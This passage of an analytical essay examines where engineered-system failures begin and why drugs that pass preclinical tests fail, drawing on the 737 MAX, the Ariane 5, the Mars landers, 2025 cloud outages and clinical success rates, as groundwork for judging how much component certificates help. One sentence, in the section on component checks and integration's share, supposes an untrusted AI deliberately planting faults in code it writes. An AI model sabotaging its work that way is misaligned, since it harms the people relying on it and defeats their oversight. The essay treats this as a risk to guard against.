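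In the standards' defense, Boeing didn't follow ARP4754 properly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found "numerous instances" in which Boeing's process failed to meet the standard's objectives. For example, Boeing kept assumptions and requirements in separate documents, so engineers who changed a requirement might not see which assumptions the change affected. The review team also found that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete function.

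But better compliance might not have corrected the assumption about pilots, which came from official guidance and which Boeing used for all its models. In a letter with the findings, the team's chair, Christopher Hart, warned that compliance with every applicable rule "does not necessarily ensure safety".

### Does it help to write the judgements down?

The standards allow for judgement where engineers can't calculate an answer. ISO 26262 requires a team to record its ratings and reasons so that others can challenge them. According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, "verbal statements are not enough", and reviewers must be more independent at higher safety levels. For some level D work, reviewers must come from outside the department responsible for the product.

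Records also help the industry learn from accidents. Investigators could identify the exact revision at which Boeing's analysis of MCAS stopped and the assumptions that failed. Rushby credits much of aviation's safety record to careful accident investigations, which inform later standards. He wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error. That is strong evidence that the system as a whole works, although he adds that the companies' experience and slow change in aircraft design may be part of the reason.

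Critics reply that a recorded judgement can still be wrong. Rushby objected in an earlier talk, *Scientific Certification*, that standards such as DO-178B offer "no causal or evidential link from processes to goals". The people who wrote these standards presumably had reasons for thinking that the required work would make software safe, but they didn't write those reasons down as an argument. Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct that argument and found it hard to tell how the evidence connects to the conclusions.

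An explicit argument doesn't guarantee safety either. Some industries require a *safety case*, in which a company sets out why its system is safe and supports each claim with evidence. The British military aircraft Nimrod had one, but after a Nimrod crashed in 2006, an independent review found the safety case worthless.

Like two redundant brake units, an engineer and a reviewer can both fail for the same reason. If both rely on the same guidance about pilots, the reviewer is unlikely to notice that it is wrong. On the 737 MAX, the reviewers also lacked time and information. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, while about 1,500 people at Boeing did certification work on the FAA's behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team believed that more FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. The House committee's majority staff blamed "grossly insufficient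 oversight by the FAA", as well as Boeing's assumptions and lack of transparency, in a report quoted in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020).

Some of these judgements can be tested by experiment. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop reliable methods for testing how pilots respond to failures and all the alerts that accompany them. Boeing's simulator tests might well have shown that pilots took too long to recognise the problem if the false warnings had been switched on, but someone would first have had to realise that the warnings mattered.

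## Where do failures of engineered systems begin?

The 737 MAX crashes began with wrong assumptions about pilots, but two crashes can't show how often failures begin that way. To estimate *f*, the share of failures that certificates could prevent, researchers need to collect many failures and assign a cause to each, which they call *coding*. Several groups have done this for spacecraft, control systems and cloud services. Most found more problems in requirements and in the interfaces between parts than in ordinary programming mistakes. But their percentages depend heavily on which failures they collected and what they counted as a cause.

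### Counting causes

Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied 387 software errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The blog post *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) summarises the results, which Lutz published in 1993. Of the 387 errors, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo had potential effects serious enough to count as safety-related. For each error, Lutz looked for the fault in the program, the human mistake that led to it, and the weakness in the process that made the mistake likely.

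In 52% of the safety-related Voyager errors and 47% of the Galileo ones, the software had the required function but performed it wrongly. The other errors were omitted operations, wrong limits or conditions, and faulty interactions with other components. Apart from the interaction faults, the errors arose mainly because people had misunderstood or overlooked a requirement. Nearly half of those mistakes involved a requirement nobody had identified. The interaction faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, and rarely from within one. Dividing a project among teams creates more places for such faults.

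These figures are hard to turn into a value for *f*. A proof would catch software that performs a function wrongly, but only if the formal requirement didn't contain the same misunderstanding.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed 34 failures of control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes as inadequate specification (44%), changes after commissioning (20%), design and implementation (15%), operation and maintenance (15%), and installation and commissioning (6%). The often-quoted 44% represents only 15 incidents, so even if the 34 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. The analysis is also old, since HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats it from the 1995 edition. HSE sorted the failures by project stage and had no category for integration.

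Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* describes a larger collection of 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly in spaceflight and aviation, which two NASA teams spent two years classifying. The teams attributed only 16% of the incidents to traditional programming mistakes. They judged that extra code could have prevented 40%, typically by handling a situation that nobody had foreseen. In 2007, for example, F-22 fighters had software trouble when they crossed the International Date Line. Prokop doubts that anyone would have thought to write a requirement about the date line, and suggests that realistic testing might have been a better way to find the problem.

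None of the 55 incidents came from a compiler, a programming language, an operating system or a development tool. The trusted base therefore seems to cause few accidents of this kind, although an attacker could still target it.

Other spacecraft engineers report similar experiences. A team preparing an interplanetary mission traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, according to NASA (2013). Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, add that engineers on complicated projects keep discovering requirements after the system is in use.

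### Five spacecraft losses

In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004), Leveson compared five accidents, using mainly the official reports. She argues that in all but perhaps one, the software did exactly what its requirements and design called for, and the requirements were wrong.

The clearest case is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence in 1996. Its guidance software came from the Ariane 4 and used 16 bits to store a value that depended on horizontal velocity, which was always enough on the older rocket. The Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value overflowed, and the main and backup computers both shut down, as they were designed to do after a hardware fault. In terms of contracts, the software made an assumption about velocity that only the Ariane 4 satisfied, so a correct proof of the software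 for that rocket would not have applied to the Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the specification, so reviewers had little chance of noticing the problem.

The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its leg sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about these signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

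Leveson's possible exception is a Titan rocket that left a military satellite in a useless orbit, also in 1999. An engineer had entered a wrong constant in a file. A separate company was responsible for independent verification, but its staff tested the software with default values instead of the constants loaded for the flight.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on September 23, 1999, because two programs used different units. On its way to Mars, the spacecraft fired small thrusters to shed unwanted rotation, and each firing also pushed it slightly off course. Software from the builder, Lockheed Martin, calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file. Navigators at JPL used the file to work out where the spacecraft was heading.

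The file gave the pushes in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software expected newton-seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so a push of 44.5 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 10, and the software counted it as 10 newton-seconds. Each error was tiny, but they accumulated over nine months. The navigators had planned for the orbiter to pass about 226 kilometres above Mars, but it came within about 57 kilometres, too deep in the atmosphere to survive.

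Leveson describes several missed chances to find the mistake. Before launch, testers checked the file against hand calculations that contained the same error. For the first four months of the flight, the navigators couldn't use the files because of formatting errors and wrong data about the spacecraft's orientation. Within a week once the files were fixed, the numbers looked too small. The navigators mentioned discrepancies informally, but the warnings didn't reach the people who could have acted on them. The spacecraft was also sending back data that could have exposed the error, but the operators learned this only long after launch.

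People disagree about how the wrong units got into the file. The official investigation blamed the failure to use metric units and recommended training programmers to follow the interface specification. The journalist James Oberg reported that JPL had never specified the units. The developers said they had reused software from an earlier Mars mission, whose interface specification required metric units. They said the old thruster equation included the conversion factor 4.45 without a comment to identify it. When they replaced it with an equation in English units that the manufacturer had supplied for the new thrusters, they left out the factor.

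These accounts have different consequences for certificates. If the developers are right, the interface was specified adequately and one component violated the specification. Checking that component alone could have caught the error, for instance with a programming language that attaches a unit to every number. If Oberg is right, each program could have passed a perfect check against its own specification. The orbiter is the standard example of an integration failure, but on the developers' account it is a rather poor fit for Leveson's description of correct software with wrong requirements.

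### Failures between cloud systems

*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) strictly defines an interaction failure as a case where two independently maintained systems are inconsistent with each other, even though each meets its own specification. In one Google outage, a monitor that was no longer in use reported that the system handling user identities was using 0 resources. The system that sets quotas treated this as a forecast of demand and cut the identity system's quota, which also took down Gmail and YouTube.

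The researchers read 55 public incident reports, 20 each from Google and Microsoft Azure and 15 from Amazon, and judged that 11 (20%) fitted the definition. The median length of these 11 outages was 106 minutes. The definition excludes cases where one system goes down and others fail without it, as well as faults between components of a single system, so the full share of integration failures could be well above 20%.

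Public reports rarely give the technical cause in detail, so Tang and colleagues also examined bug reports for seven widely used open-source systems. Two researchers classified each report independently, and a senior colleague helped when they disagreed. The team found 120 interaction failures, about half of which involved data. For example, the file store HDFS gave the size of compressed files as −1, but the data-processing program Spark rejected files with a negative size.

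Spark's developers fixed this by changing the check to allow −1. Other programs that read from HDFS could still fail the same way. In 40% of the cases with a fix, developers only added a check or better error handling and left the interaction unchanged.

Formal methods could prevent many of these failures. More than half of the fixes were in "connector" modules, which make up less than 5% of the code, so a modest amount of verification there could prevent many problems. But somebody has to write precise specifications of the data that passes between systems, and keep both sides to them as the systems change. Testing the connections between systems takes less work. The researchers found 15 discrepancies in recent versions by writing data through Spark and reading it through the database system Hive, or the reverse. Only 6% of Spark's own integration tests involved any of the other systems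 it depends on.

### Four outages in 2025

Amazon's report on its outage of October 19–20, 2025 describes a failure in the automation around a database called DynamoDB, on which many of its other services rely. Programs find the database through an address record. One program regularly draws up a new plan for this record, and three copies of another, called Enactors, put the plans into effect. In Amazon's Northern Virginia region, the trouble developed in four steps:

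1. An Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then ran so slowly that this check went out of date.
2. Another Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The slow Enactor replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The other Enactor deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the database.

Engineers had to restore the record by hand. The database recovered in about three hours, but by then the system that starts new virtual servers had too large a backlog to clear by itself, and some customers had problems until the afternoon.

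This was both a component failure and an integration failure. The Enactors belonged to one system, and a formal model with the requirement "never delete the plan in use" could have exposed the fault. The backlog came from the way one service depended on another. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) studies a related danger, in which a fault spreads between components and keeps reproducing itself, even in systems designed to tolerate the failure of any one component. Automation like the Enactors is becoming a common way to connect the parts of a system. *Who Watches the Watchers* (Gu, Tang and colleagues) examines 412 failures involving programs that manage cloud applications. These programs prevent many human mistakes, but a fault in one can affect everything it manages.

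Three other operators published reports on large outages that year. On June 12, new quota-checking code at Google Cloud received a policy with blank fields and crashed worldwide, because nobody had written code to handle that error. On October 29, two versions of Microsoft's control software processed customers' valid changes to their Azure settings and produced incompatible data that crashed Microsoft's servers. The crash was delayed, so the bad data passed the health checks meant to stop it from spreading. On November 18, a change to database permissions at the internet company Cloudflare doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. The file exceeded a fixed limit in the program that read it, and the program crashed.

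### Simple mistakes in error handling

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), by Ding Yuan and colleagues, gives strong evidence for checking components. The paper examines a random sample of 198 failures that users reported in five distributed systems, including HDFS. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost service or data. In 92% of these, the software detected an error that need not have been fatal, then handled it wrongly.

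Some of the mistakes were very simple. A program might detect an error and do nothing, or the code meant to handle the error might contain only a note to finish it later. The researchers wrote a tool that looks for three such patterns and requires no knowledge of a system's design. It would have prevented more than 30% of the catastrophic failures.

This result is compatible with a large role for integration, because a failure usually has several causes in sequence. Bad data may come from one system while the component that receives it lacks error handling, as happened in Google's June outage and Cloudflare's November outage. A study of where failures begin would attribute these outages to the source of the data, even though error handling in the receiving component could have stopped them. For *f*, it matters more what could have stopped a failure, and certificates look more useful by that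 measure, because a proof that a component survives every possible input, including nonsense, doesn't depend on the system that sends it. But surviving isn't always enough, since the navigation software for the Mars Climate Orbiter would still have calculated the wrong course even if it had been proved never to crash.

### Hindsight and disasters

"Missing requirement" is an easy category to overuse because, after an accident, almost anyone can write a requirement that would have prevented it. Prokop acknowledges that the teams asked whether added code could have averted each incident, and that it is much easier to know what to add afterwards. The causes of spacecraft losses such as the Mars Climate Orbiter's similarly "seem obvious in retrospect", according to Dr. Dobb's.

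Experts also classify the same accident differently. Leveson attributes the Ariane 5 loss to wrong requirements, but Prokop's teams listed it as a traditional programming mistake because the programmers could have protected the 16-bit value against overflow. Prokop's table locates the Mars Climate Orbiter error in "data", whereas Tang and colleagues call it a classic interaction failure. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight*, a review of more than two dozen mishaps, warns that it is sometimes difficult to attribute an accident to software at all.

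The choice of cases adds another bias. Investigators mostly study disasters, and engineers already have good defences against single component failures, so fewer of those failures become disasters. Suppose a service has 90 component failures and 10 integration failures in a year. Backups prevent outages in 89 of the component failures but only five of the integration failures. The operator investigates the six outages and finds that five of them, or 83%, began in integration, although integration caused only 10% of all failures. Reporting can also hide integration failures. Tang and colleagues note that people are more likely to report a crash than a silent error, so disagreements between systems that silently corrupt results may be missing from their sample.

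### How good component checks raise integration's share

A high share of integration failures can even be a sign that component checking works. Suppose a project starts with 80 component faults and 20 integration faults, and the engineers introduce checks that remove 90% of the component faults:

| | Without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Component faults | 80 | 8 |
| Integration faults | 20 | 20 |
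| Total | 100 | 28 |
| Integration's share | 20% | 71% |

Integration's share of the faults more than triples, to 71%, because the total falls by 72% while the number of integration faults stays the same. Someone who saw only the 71% might conclude that checking components was a waste of effort.

Most of the evidence has been filtered like this. The errors Lutz studied had survived whatever checks came before integration, faults that force a chip respin have survived formal checks of the circuit, and the bugs that people find in proved software have survived the proofs. Few studies record how many faults the earlier checks removed, and without that number nobody can work out the original mix. If the checks remove a share *r* of the component faults and eight remain, there were 8/(1 − *r*) to begin with, which is 80 if *r* is 90% but only 16 if *r* is 50%. So the same 71% is compatible with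 an original component share of 80% or 44%.

The relevant mix of faults depends on the decision. A team that already tests its components well and is considering adding certificates should start from the 28 faults that remain. Even perfect component certificates would remove only eight of them, so *f* is 29%. A team that plans to replace its existing tests with certificates should start from all 100 faults, for which *f* is 80%. If an untrusted AI writes the components, the figures from past projects may not apply, because its mistakes, and any faults it plants on purpose, could be distributed quite differently from human engineers' mistakes.

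## Why do drugs that pass preclinical tests fail in patients?

Engineers could usually trace the rocket and cloud service failures in these studies to a part or an assumption, because they had built the systems themselves. Drug developers have no specification for the human body, so they first test candidate drugs on stand-ins for the patient, such as a purified protein, a dish of cells or a mouse. Candidates that pass these *preclinical* tests go on to trials in people, where more than nine in ten fail. Often the earlier results were correct for the stand-in but didn't hold in patients.

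### From a target to an approved drug

Suppose a company wants a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. It chooses a *target*, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease, and looks for a molecule that blocks it.

| Step | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Target choice | The protein is unusually active in scarred lungs | Whether it causes the scarring or only accompanies it |
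| Binding assay | The molecule attaches to the purified protein | Whether enough of it reaches the protein in a living lung |
| Cell tests | The molecule enters cells and changes what they do | Whether cells in a dish behave like an organ |
| Animal efficacy | Treated animals have less scarring than untreated ones | Whether the human disease works the same way |
| Toxicology | Animals tolerate certain doses | Harms that occur only in people, or only rarely |
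| Phase 1 | A few dozen people, often healthy, tolerate the drug | Whether it treats the disease |
| Phase 2 | Some patients improve at a certain dose | Whether the benefit is real, lasting and large enough to matter |
| Phase 3 | Many patients do better than a comparison group | Rare or slow harms, and effects in patients unlike those in the trial |
| Approval | The regulator judges that the benefits outweigh the risks | The same questions, plus harmful combinations with other drugs |

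The binding assay is among the most exact of these steps. Chemists describe the strength of binding by a concentration *K*, at which the molecule occupies half of the target. At a concentration *C*, it occupies a share

*C* / (*C* + *K*).

If *K* is 10 nanomolar, a drug concentration of 90 nanomolar blocks 90% of the protein. Another laboratory can measure *K* again, and a succinct proof could show that the software calculated it correctly from the recorded data. But if only 5 nanomolar reaches the scarred tissue, the drug blocks 33% of the protein there. And if the protein is a by-product of scarring, blocking all of it won't help the patient.

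### How many candidates get through

Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives success rates for 2014 to 2023. Applied to 1,000 drugs entering phase 1, they work out as follows:

| Stage | Share that pass | Drugs left |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47% | 470 |
| Phase 2 | 28% | 132 |
| Phase 3 | 55% | 72 |
| Regulator's review | 92% | 67 |

The lowest pass rate is in phase 2, where most drugs face their first real test of whether they work.

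Older estimates were mostly higher. Michael Hay and colleagues estimated the overall rate at 10.4% for 2003 to 2011. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* found a fall from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013, followed by a recovery. These studies used different databases and counting rules, so small differences between their results mean little.

A success rate can fall for good reasons. Norstella attributes part of the decline to *biomarkers*, measurable signs such as the level of a protein in the blood, which let companies drop weak drugs before paying for large trials. But success rates have also fallen in phase 3, where failures are the most expensive. The chance of approval also varies widely by disease. According to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, a new drug in phase 1 has a 19.1% chance of approval if it treats a blood disease,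 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for a respiratory disease.

### Efficacy, safety and business

A drug can fail because it doesn't work, because it harms people or because the company stops paying for it. *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites one set of late-stage failures, of which 57% were due to lack of efficacy, 17% to safety problems and 22% to commercial reasons.

*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026), a broader synthesis, combined 36 datasets from 1963 to 2016. On average, companies gave biological reasons, mostly poor efficacy or safety, for 77% of clinical failures. The other reasons were commercial, strategic or undisclosed. The overall failure rate fell from 90% in the 1960s to 80% in the 1980s, then rose to about 91% in the 2010s.

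Commercial failures are weak evidence about the preclinical tests, because a drug that a company dropped to save money might have worked. The share of failures that are commercial is also uncertain, since a company that drops a disappointing drug may prefer to call the decision a change of strategy.

Several of the synthesis's authors disclose that they work for groups that oppose animal experiments or for companies that develop alternatives. A critic, Dr. Groenen, objected that drugs may lack efficacy because developers chose the wrong target, dose or patients, and not necessarily because of the animal models. Filipova and colleagues replied that they had not measured how well animal tests predict human results, and that Groenen's sources don't show that developers' choices cause most efficacy failures. Both points are fair, because a record that a drug "lacked efficacy" doesn't show which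 earlier inference was wrong.

### Two tests with the same blind spot

Suppose the company has 1,000 candidates, of which 20 would help patients, but nobody knows which. A test in mice passes 80% of those 20 and 30% of the other 980:

0.8 × 20 + 0.3 × 980 = 16 + 294 = 310.

Of the 310 candidates that pass, 16 work, which is 5.2%, compared with 2% before the test. If the company started with 10,000 similar candidates, 3,100 would pass and 160 of those would work, which is still 5.2%.

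The company now adds a second test that, across all 1,000 candidates, has the same two pass rates. Its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first:

| How the second test treats the 310 | Pass both | Of these, work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its mistakes are independent: it passes 80% of the 16 and 30% of the 294 | 101 | 13 | 12.7% |
| It shares the blind spot: it passes all of the 16 and 90% of the 294 | 281 | 16 | 5.7% |
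| It shares the blind spot and loses some good drugs: it passes 85% of the 16 and 95% of the 294 | 293 | 14 | 4.6% |

Researchers often scar the lungs of mice with a chemical. Unlike patients' scars, these partly heal by themselves, so a drug that only speeds up natural healing could pass one test after another in such mice. Repeating the experiment with more animals and stricter procedures would remove flukes but not this result, because the drug does help the mice.

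### Why a better test beats a bigger search

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, distinguish a test's *reliability* from its *predictive validity*. A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. Its predictive validity is how closely its ranking of candidates would match their ranking on a later, more definitive measure, such as a clinical trial, if samples were large enough to remove chance. Larger samples improve reliability, but they can't raise predictive validity above the limit set by the model used in the test.

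In their calculation, each candidate has a test score *Y* and a true value *R*, which both follow a bell curve and have a correlation *ρ*. The company keeps candidates whose score is above a threshold *y*, and a candidate succeeds if its true value is above a threshold *r*. The share of kept candidates that succeed is

P(*R* ≥ *r* | *Y* ≥ *y*).

Suppose one candidate in 100 is good enough to succeed and the company keeps only the best-scoring one in 1,000. If the correlation between test scores and performance in patients is 0.4, about 14% of the kept candidates succeed. If the company screens ten times as many and keeps one in 10,000, the share rises to 21%. If it instead improves the test so that the correlation is 0.5, the share rises to 23%. With a correlation of 0.1, screening ten times as many raises the share only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

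Using several weak tests is also a poor substitute for using one good test. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, 10% of all candidates would succeed and each test passes the top 10%. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good drug for every 14 candidates screened. With two tests that have correlations of 0.7, it takes 33 candidates to find one good drug, and with three that have correlations of 0.6, it takes 70. The single test also leaves fewer bad drugs among those that pass.

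Scannell and Bosley use this result to explain why drugs became more expensive to develop even as research tools became faster. In the 1980s and 1990s, the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold, and DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. They suggest that good models of a disease lead to good drugs, and companies then have less reason to keep working on that disease. Research moves to diseases with worse models, and a small loss of validity can cancel a huge gain in speed. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because developers rarely measure how well their early tests predict results in patients.

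### How well animals predict patients

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) drew on 122 reviews covering 54 diseases. It looked at 281 therapies that researchers had first tested in animals at least ten years earlier. Half had reached a study in people, 40% had reached a randomised trial, and 5% had been approved.

The same paper reports 86% agreement between animal and human studies. This figure is a ratio of how often human and animal studies of a therapy had positive results, not the share of animal results that later proved right, so it doesn't contradict the 5%. Across the 62 therapies in this comparison, 79% of animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of clinical studies and 50% of randomised trials, so agreement weakens as the human evidence becomes more rigorous.

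Some therapies may have lacked a company willing to develop them, so the 5% doesn't measure the accuracy of animal tests either. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of rodent studies of acute injuries, found many outcomes between success and failure. Of 83 drug therapies with known outcomes, three were clear successes, four were successes with caveats, and 29 were approved, but for a different condition.

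Ineichen and colleagues describe two kinds of weakness in animal studies. Many studies lack randomisation or blinding, so researchers may unintentionally favour the treated animals, a problem that better-run experiments would fix. The second weakness is that the animal model differs from patients, which can make even a flawless experiment a poor guide. Researchers often test stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while most patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4 minutes.

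Toxicology has the same problem. The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab worked in both animals and patients, but a virus that rodents don't carry caused a severe side effect in people, so testing more rodents would not have revealed it. Animal tests do reduce the risk to the first volunteers. In an industry database that Filipova and colleagues cite, 86% of the drugs that showed no toxicity in animals also showed none in people. But the animal tests had flagged only 48% of the drugs that proved toxic in people.

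### Evidence from human genes

Researchers can use genetics to test a drug target in people before anyone makes the drug. Some people inherit a weak version of the gene for PCSK9, a protein that affects cholesterol, and have low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks. This suggested that blocking the protein with a drug would help other people. Regulators approved the first such drugs in 2015.

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, measured how much genetic evidence helps. They collected 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease and checked whether variants of the target's gene were linked to the same disease or a very similar one. Pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to the market as pairs without it. The factor was 3.7 when the evidence came from a database of mainly single-gene disorders.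 In most disease areas, the advantage was largest in phases 2 and 3, where efficacy matters most.

Even so, most drugs with genetic support fail. If genetic support multiplied the chance of success by 2.6 and the overall rate were Norstella's 6.7%, supported drugs would succeed about 16% of the time. A link between a gene and a disease also doesn't guarantee a useful target. For type 2 diabetes, approved drugs act on four of the 19 genes with single-gene evidence, but on only two of the 645 genes that large population studies have linked to the disease since 2020.

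Researchers discovered most of the genetic support after the drug programmes had begun, so enthusiasm for genetics is unlikely to have caused the successes, but it also means that few companies have tested the approach by choosing targets for their genetic support. The size of the effect also depends on the trial records. *ct-validation*, a 2026 benchmark, reproduced the result with a factor of 2.63 using commercial trial data, but got only about 1.5 to 1.6 with several pooled public sources and 2.92 with one curated public source. The direction of the effect seems solid, and *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* found that trials that stopped early were less likely to have genetic support.

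Companies can also improve several steps at once. AstraZeneca raised its success rate from 4% to 19% after changing how it chose targets, doses, biomarkers and patients, among other things. Because it made these changes together, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

### Drugs designed by AI

AI can propose a target, design a molecule for a known target, or both. So far, the clinical results are better for safety than for efficacy. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that close to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, compared with 40% to 65% historically, but only about 40% passed phase 2, in line with past averages. These figures come from 75 molecules that had entered trials by 2023, most of which were still being tested.

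Newer data show a similar pattern. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares programmes at small companies that used AI with programmes at similar companies that didn't. In the latest three-year window, 75% of the AI programmes passed phase 1, a much higher rate than for the others, but the phase 2 rates were about the same. Too few programmes had finished phase 3 to compare.

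Raising the phase 1 rate from 47% to 75% would still increase overall success from 6.7% to 10.6%, if Norstella's other rates stayed the same. Critics reply that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway. The pattern also fits the available training data. Chemists have long records of which molecules are toxic or poorly absorbed, but much less evidence about which new targets will cure a disease.

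Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is a more demanding test, because AI helped choose its target, a protein called TNIK, as well as design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more at the end than at the start, while those on placebo lost 20 millilitres. But each group had only 17 or 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in a phase 3 trial, which should show much more clearly whether the drug works.

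Other candidates have already failed. Verge Genomics used AI to find a treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but it didn't get past an early trial, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

### Replacing animal tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is moving away from animal tests. A 2022 law, the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, lets companies support a first human trial with other methods, such as computer models and *organ chips*, small devices that keep human cells in conditions resembling those in an organ. In April 2025 the agency published a plan to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years, starting with antibody drugs. Antibodies are a sensible place to start because many bind well only to the human version of a protein.

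Tests on human cells avoid the difference between species, but they still differ from patients in other ways. A lung chip has no immune system unless someone adds one, and it can't reproduce decades of ageing. Groenen also argues that human-based methods face the same uncertainty about which target matters. Filipova and colleagues answer that these methods can help resolve this uncertainty because they use human biology. That may be true for some diseases, but developers have to show it for each use.

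To validate a new model, researchers need to compare its predictions with what happened in patients. The company Emulate tested its liver chip on 27 drugs whose effects on the human liver were already known. In 2022 it reported that the chip had identified 87% of the harmful drugs and raised no false alarms. Comparing the chip with animal results would have provided much weaker evidence, because a chip that agreed perfectly with mice would also miss drugs that harm people but not mice.

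Efficacy is harder to validate this way because doing so requires drugs that are known to work. Many drugs are known to damage the liver, but only a few slow lung scarring, and no approved drug reverses it. A company can therefore run a lung chip correctly, and prove that it did, without knowing whether a cure would produce a positive result on the chip.

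## Can parts that are each safe form a dangerous whole?

A lung chip can work as designed and still lead the company that relies on it to a wrong conclusion. A similar problem is more dangerous in engineered products, where every part can meet its specification and the whole can still cause harm. Safety engineers call this an accident without component failure, and ISO 21448 requires carmakers to search for such hazards. If the parts have specifications *S*₁ to *S*ₙ and the whole must never do *H*, such an accident is possible whenever all the specifications can hold while *H* happens. Certifying the parts shows that each meets its specification, but not that the specifications together rule out *H*.

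The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a harmless example from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled the rental cars, which blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived. The ferries and the devices had worked as designed.

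### The Mars Polar Lander

JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) explains that a false leg-sensor signal probably doomed the spacecraft, and that the signal was dangerous only because of how the software handled it.

Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software therefore read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two touchdown readings in a row as a landing. The descent probably went wrong in four steps:

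1. At about 1,500 metres, the legs unfolded. In tests, the jolt typically produced a false touchdown signal lasting 5 to 33 milliseconds, often long enough for two readings. The software stored "touchdown" for that leg.
2. The false signal ended, but no line of code cleared the stored value.
3. At 40 metres, the software looked for faulty sensors by checking whether any was signalling touchdown at that moment. None was, so it marked them all as healthy.
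4. The software then enabled engine shutdown, found the stored "touchdown" and switched off the engines.

The lander was descending at 13 metres per second. Falling the last 40 metres under Martian gravity would have raised its speed to

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second,

about nine times the planned landing speed.

The system requirements contained a rule that should have prevented this. They prohibited any use of the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a limit that engineers later raised to 40. They also required the software to start reading the sensors much earlier, to keep the processor's workload steady. Only the rule about early readings made it into the software requirements.

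The lander is therefore a less pure case than the ferries. The code seems to have met the software requirements, but it violated the system requirements, and JPL describes it as "not properly implemented". The code could have passed a proof against the software requirements, but an attempt to prove that those requirements were enough to meet the system requirements would have failed and exposed the missing rule, so a certificate could have covered this join.

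Engineers also missed several chances to find the mistake. A test in June 1997 showed the false signals, but the engineer responsible for the sensors didn't attend the review of the code two weeks later. In 1998 a team unfolded the legs with the software running, but a wiring error had disconnected the sensors. The team corrected the wiring but didn't repeat the test. Shortly before the landing, a group of more than 50 experts listed early engine shutdown as a possible failure, but the builder's description of the design and testing reassured them.

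An engineer revealed the mistake while testing the next lander, by pressing a touchdown button too soon, releasing it and seeing the engines shut down anyway. Adding one line of code to clear the stored value fixed the problem. The Polar Lander sent no data during its descent, so JPL couldn't exclude other causes, but its review board had "little doubt" that this was the cause.

### Safety as a property of the whole

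Leveson argues that nobody can judge the safety of a part by itself, because safety depends on how the parts interact. Engineers can find an aircraft's weight by adding up the weights of its parts, but they can't find its safety that way. Analysing parts separately works only if the parts behave the same alone as together, there are no feedback loops between them, and engineers can examine their interactions one pair of parts at a time.

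This view is right about hazards that no one has identified, as with the ferries, where no one would have thought to mention ships in the specification of a car alarm. It is too pessimistic about hazards that someone has identified, as with the Polar Lander, where somebody had written the requirement for the whole system and a check on how requirements were divided among the parts could have used it.

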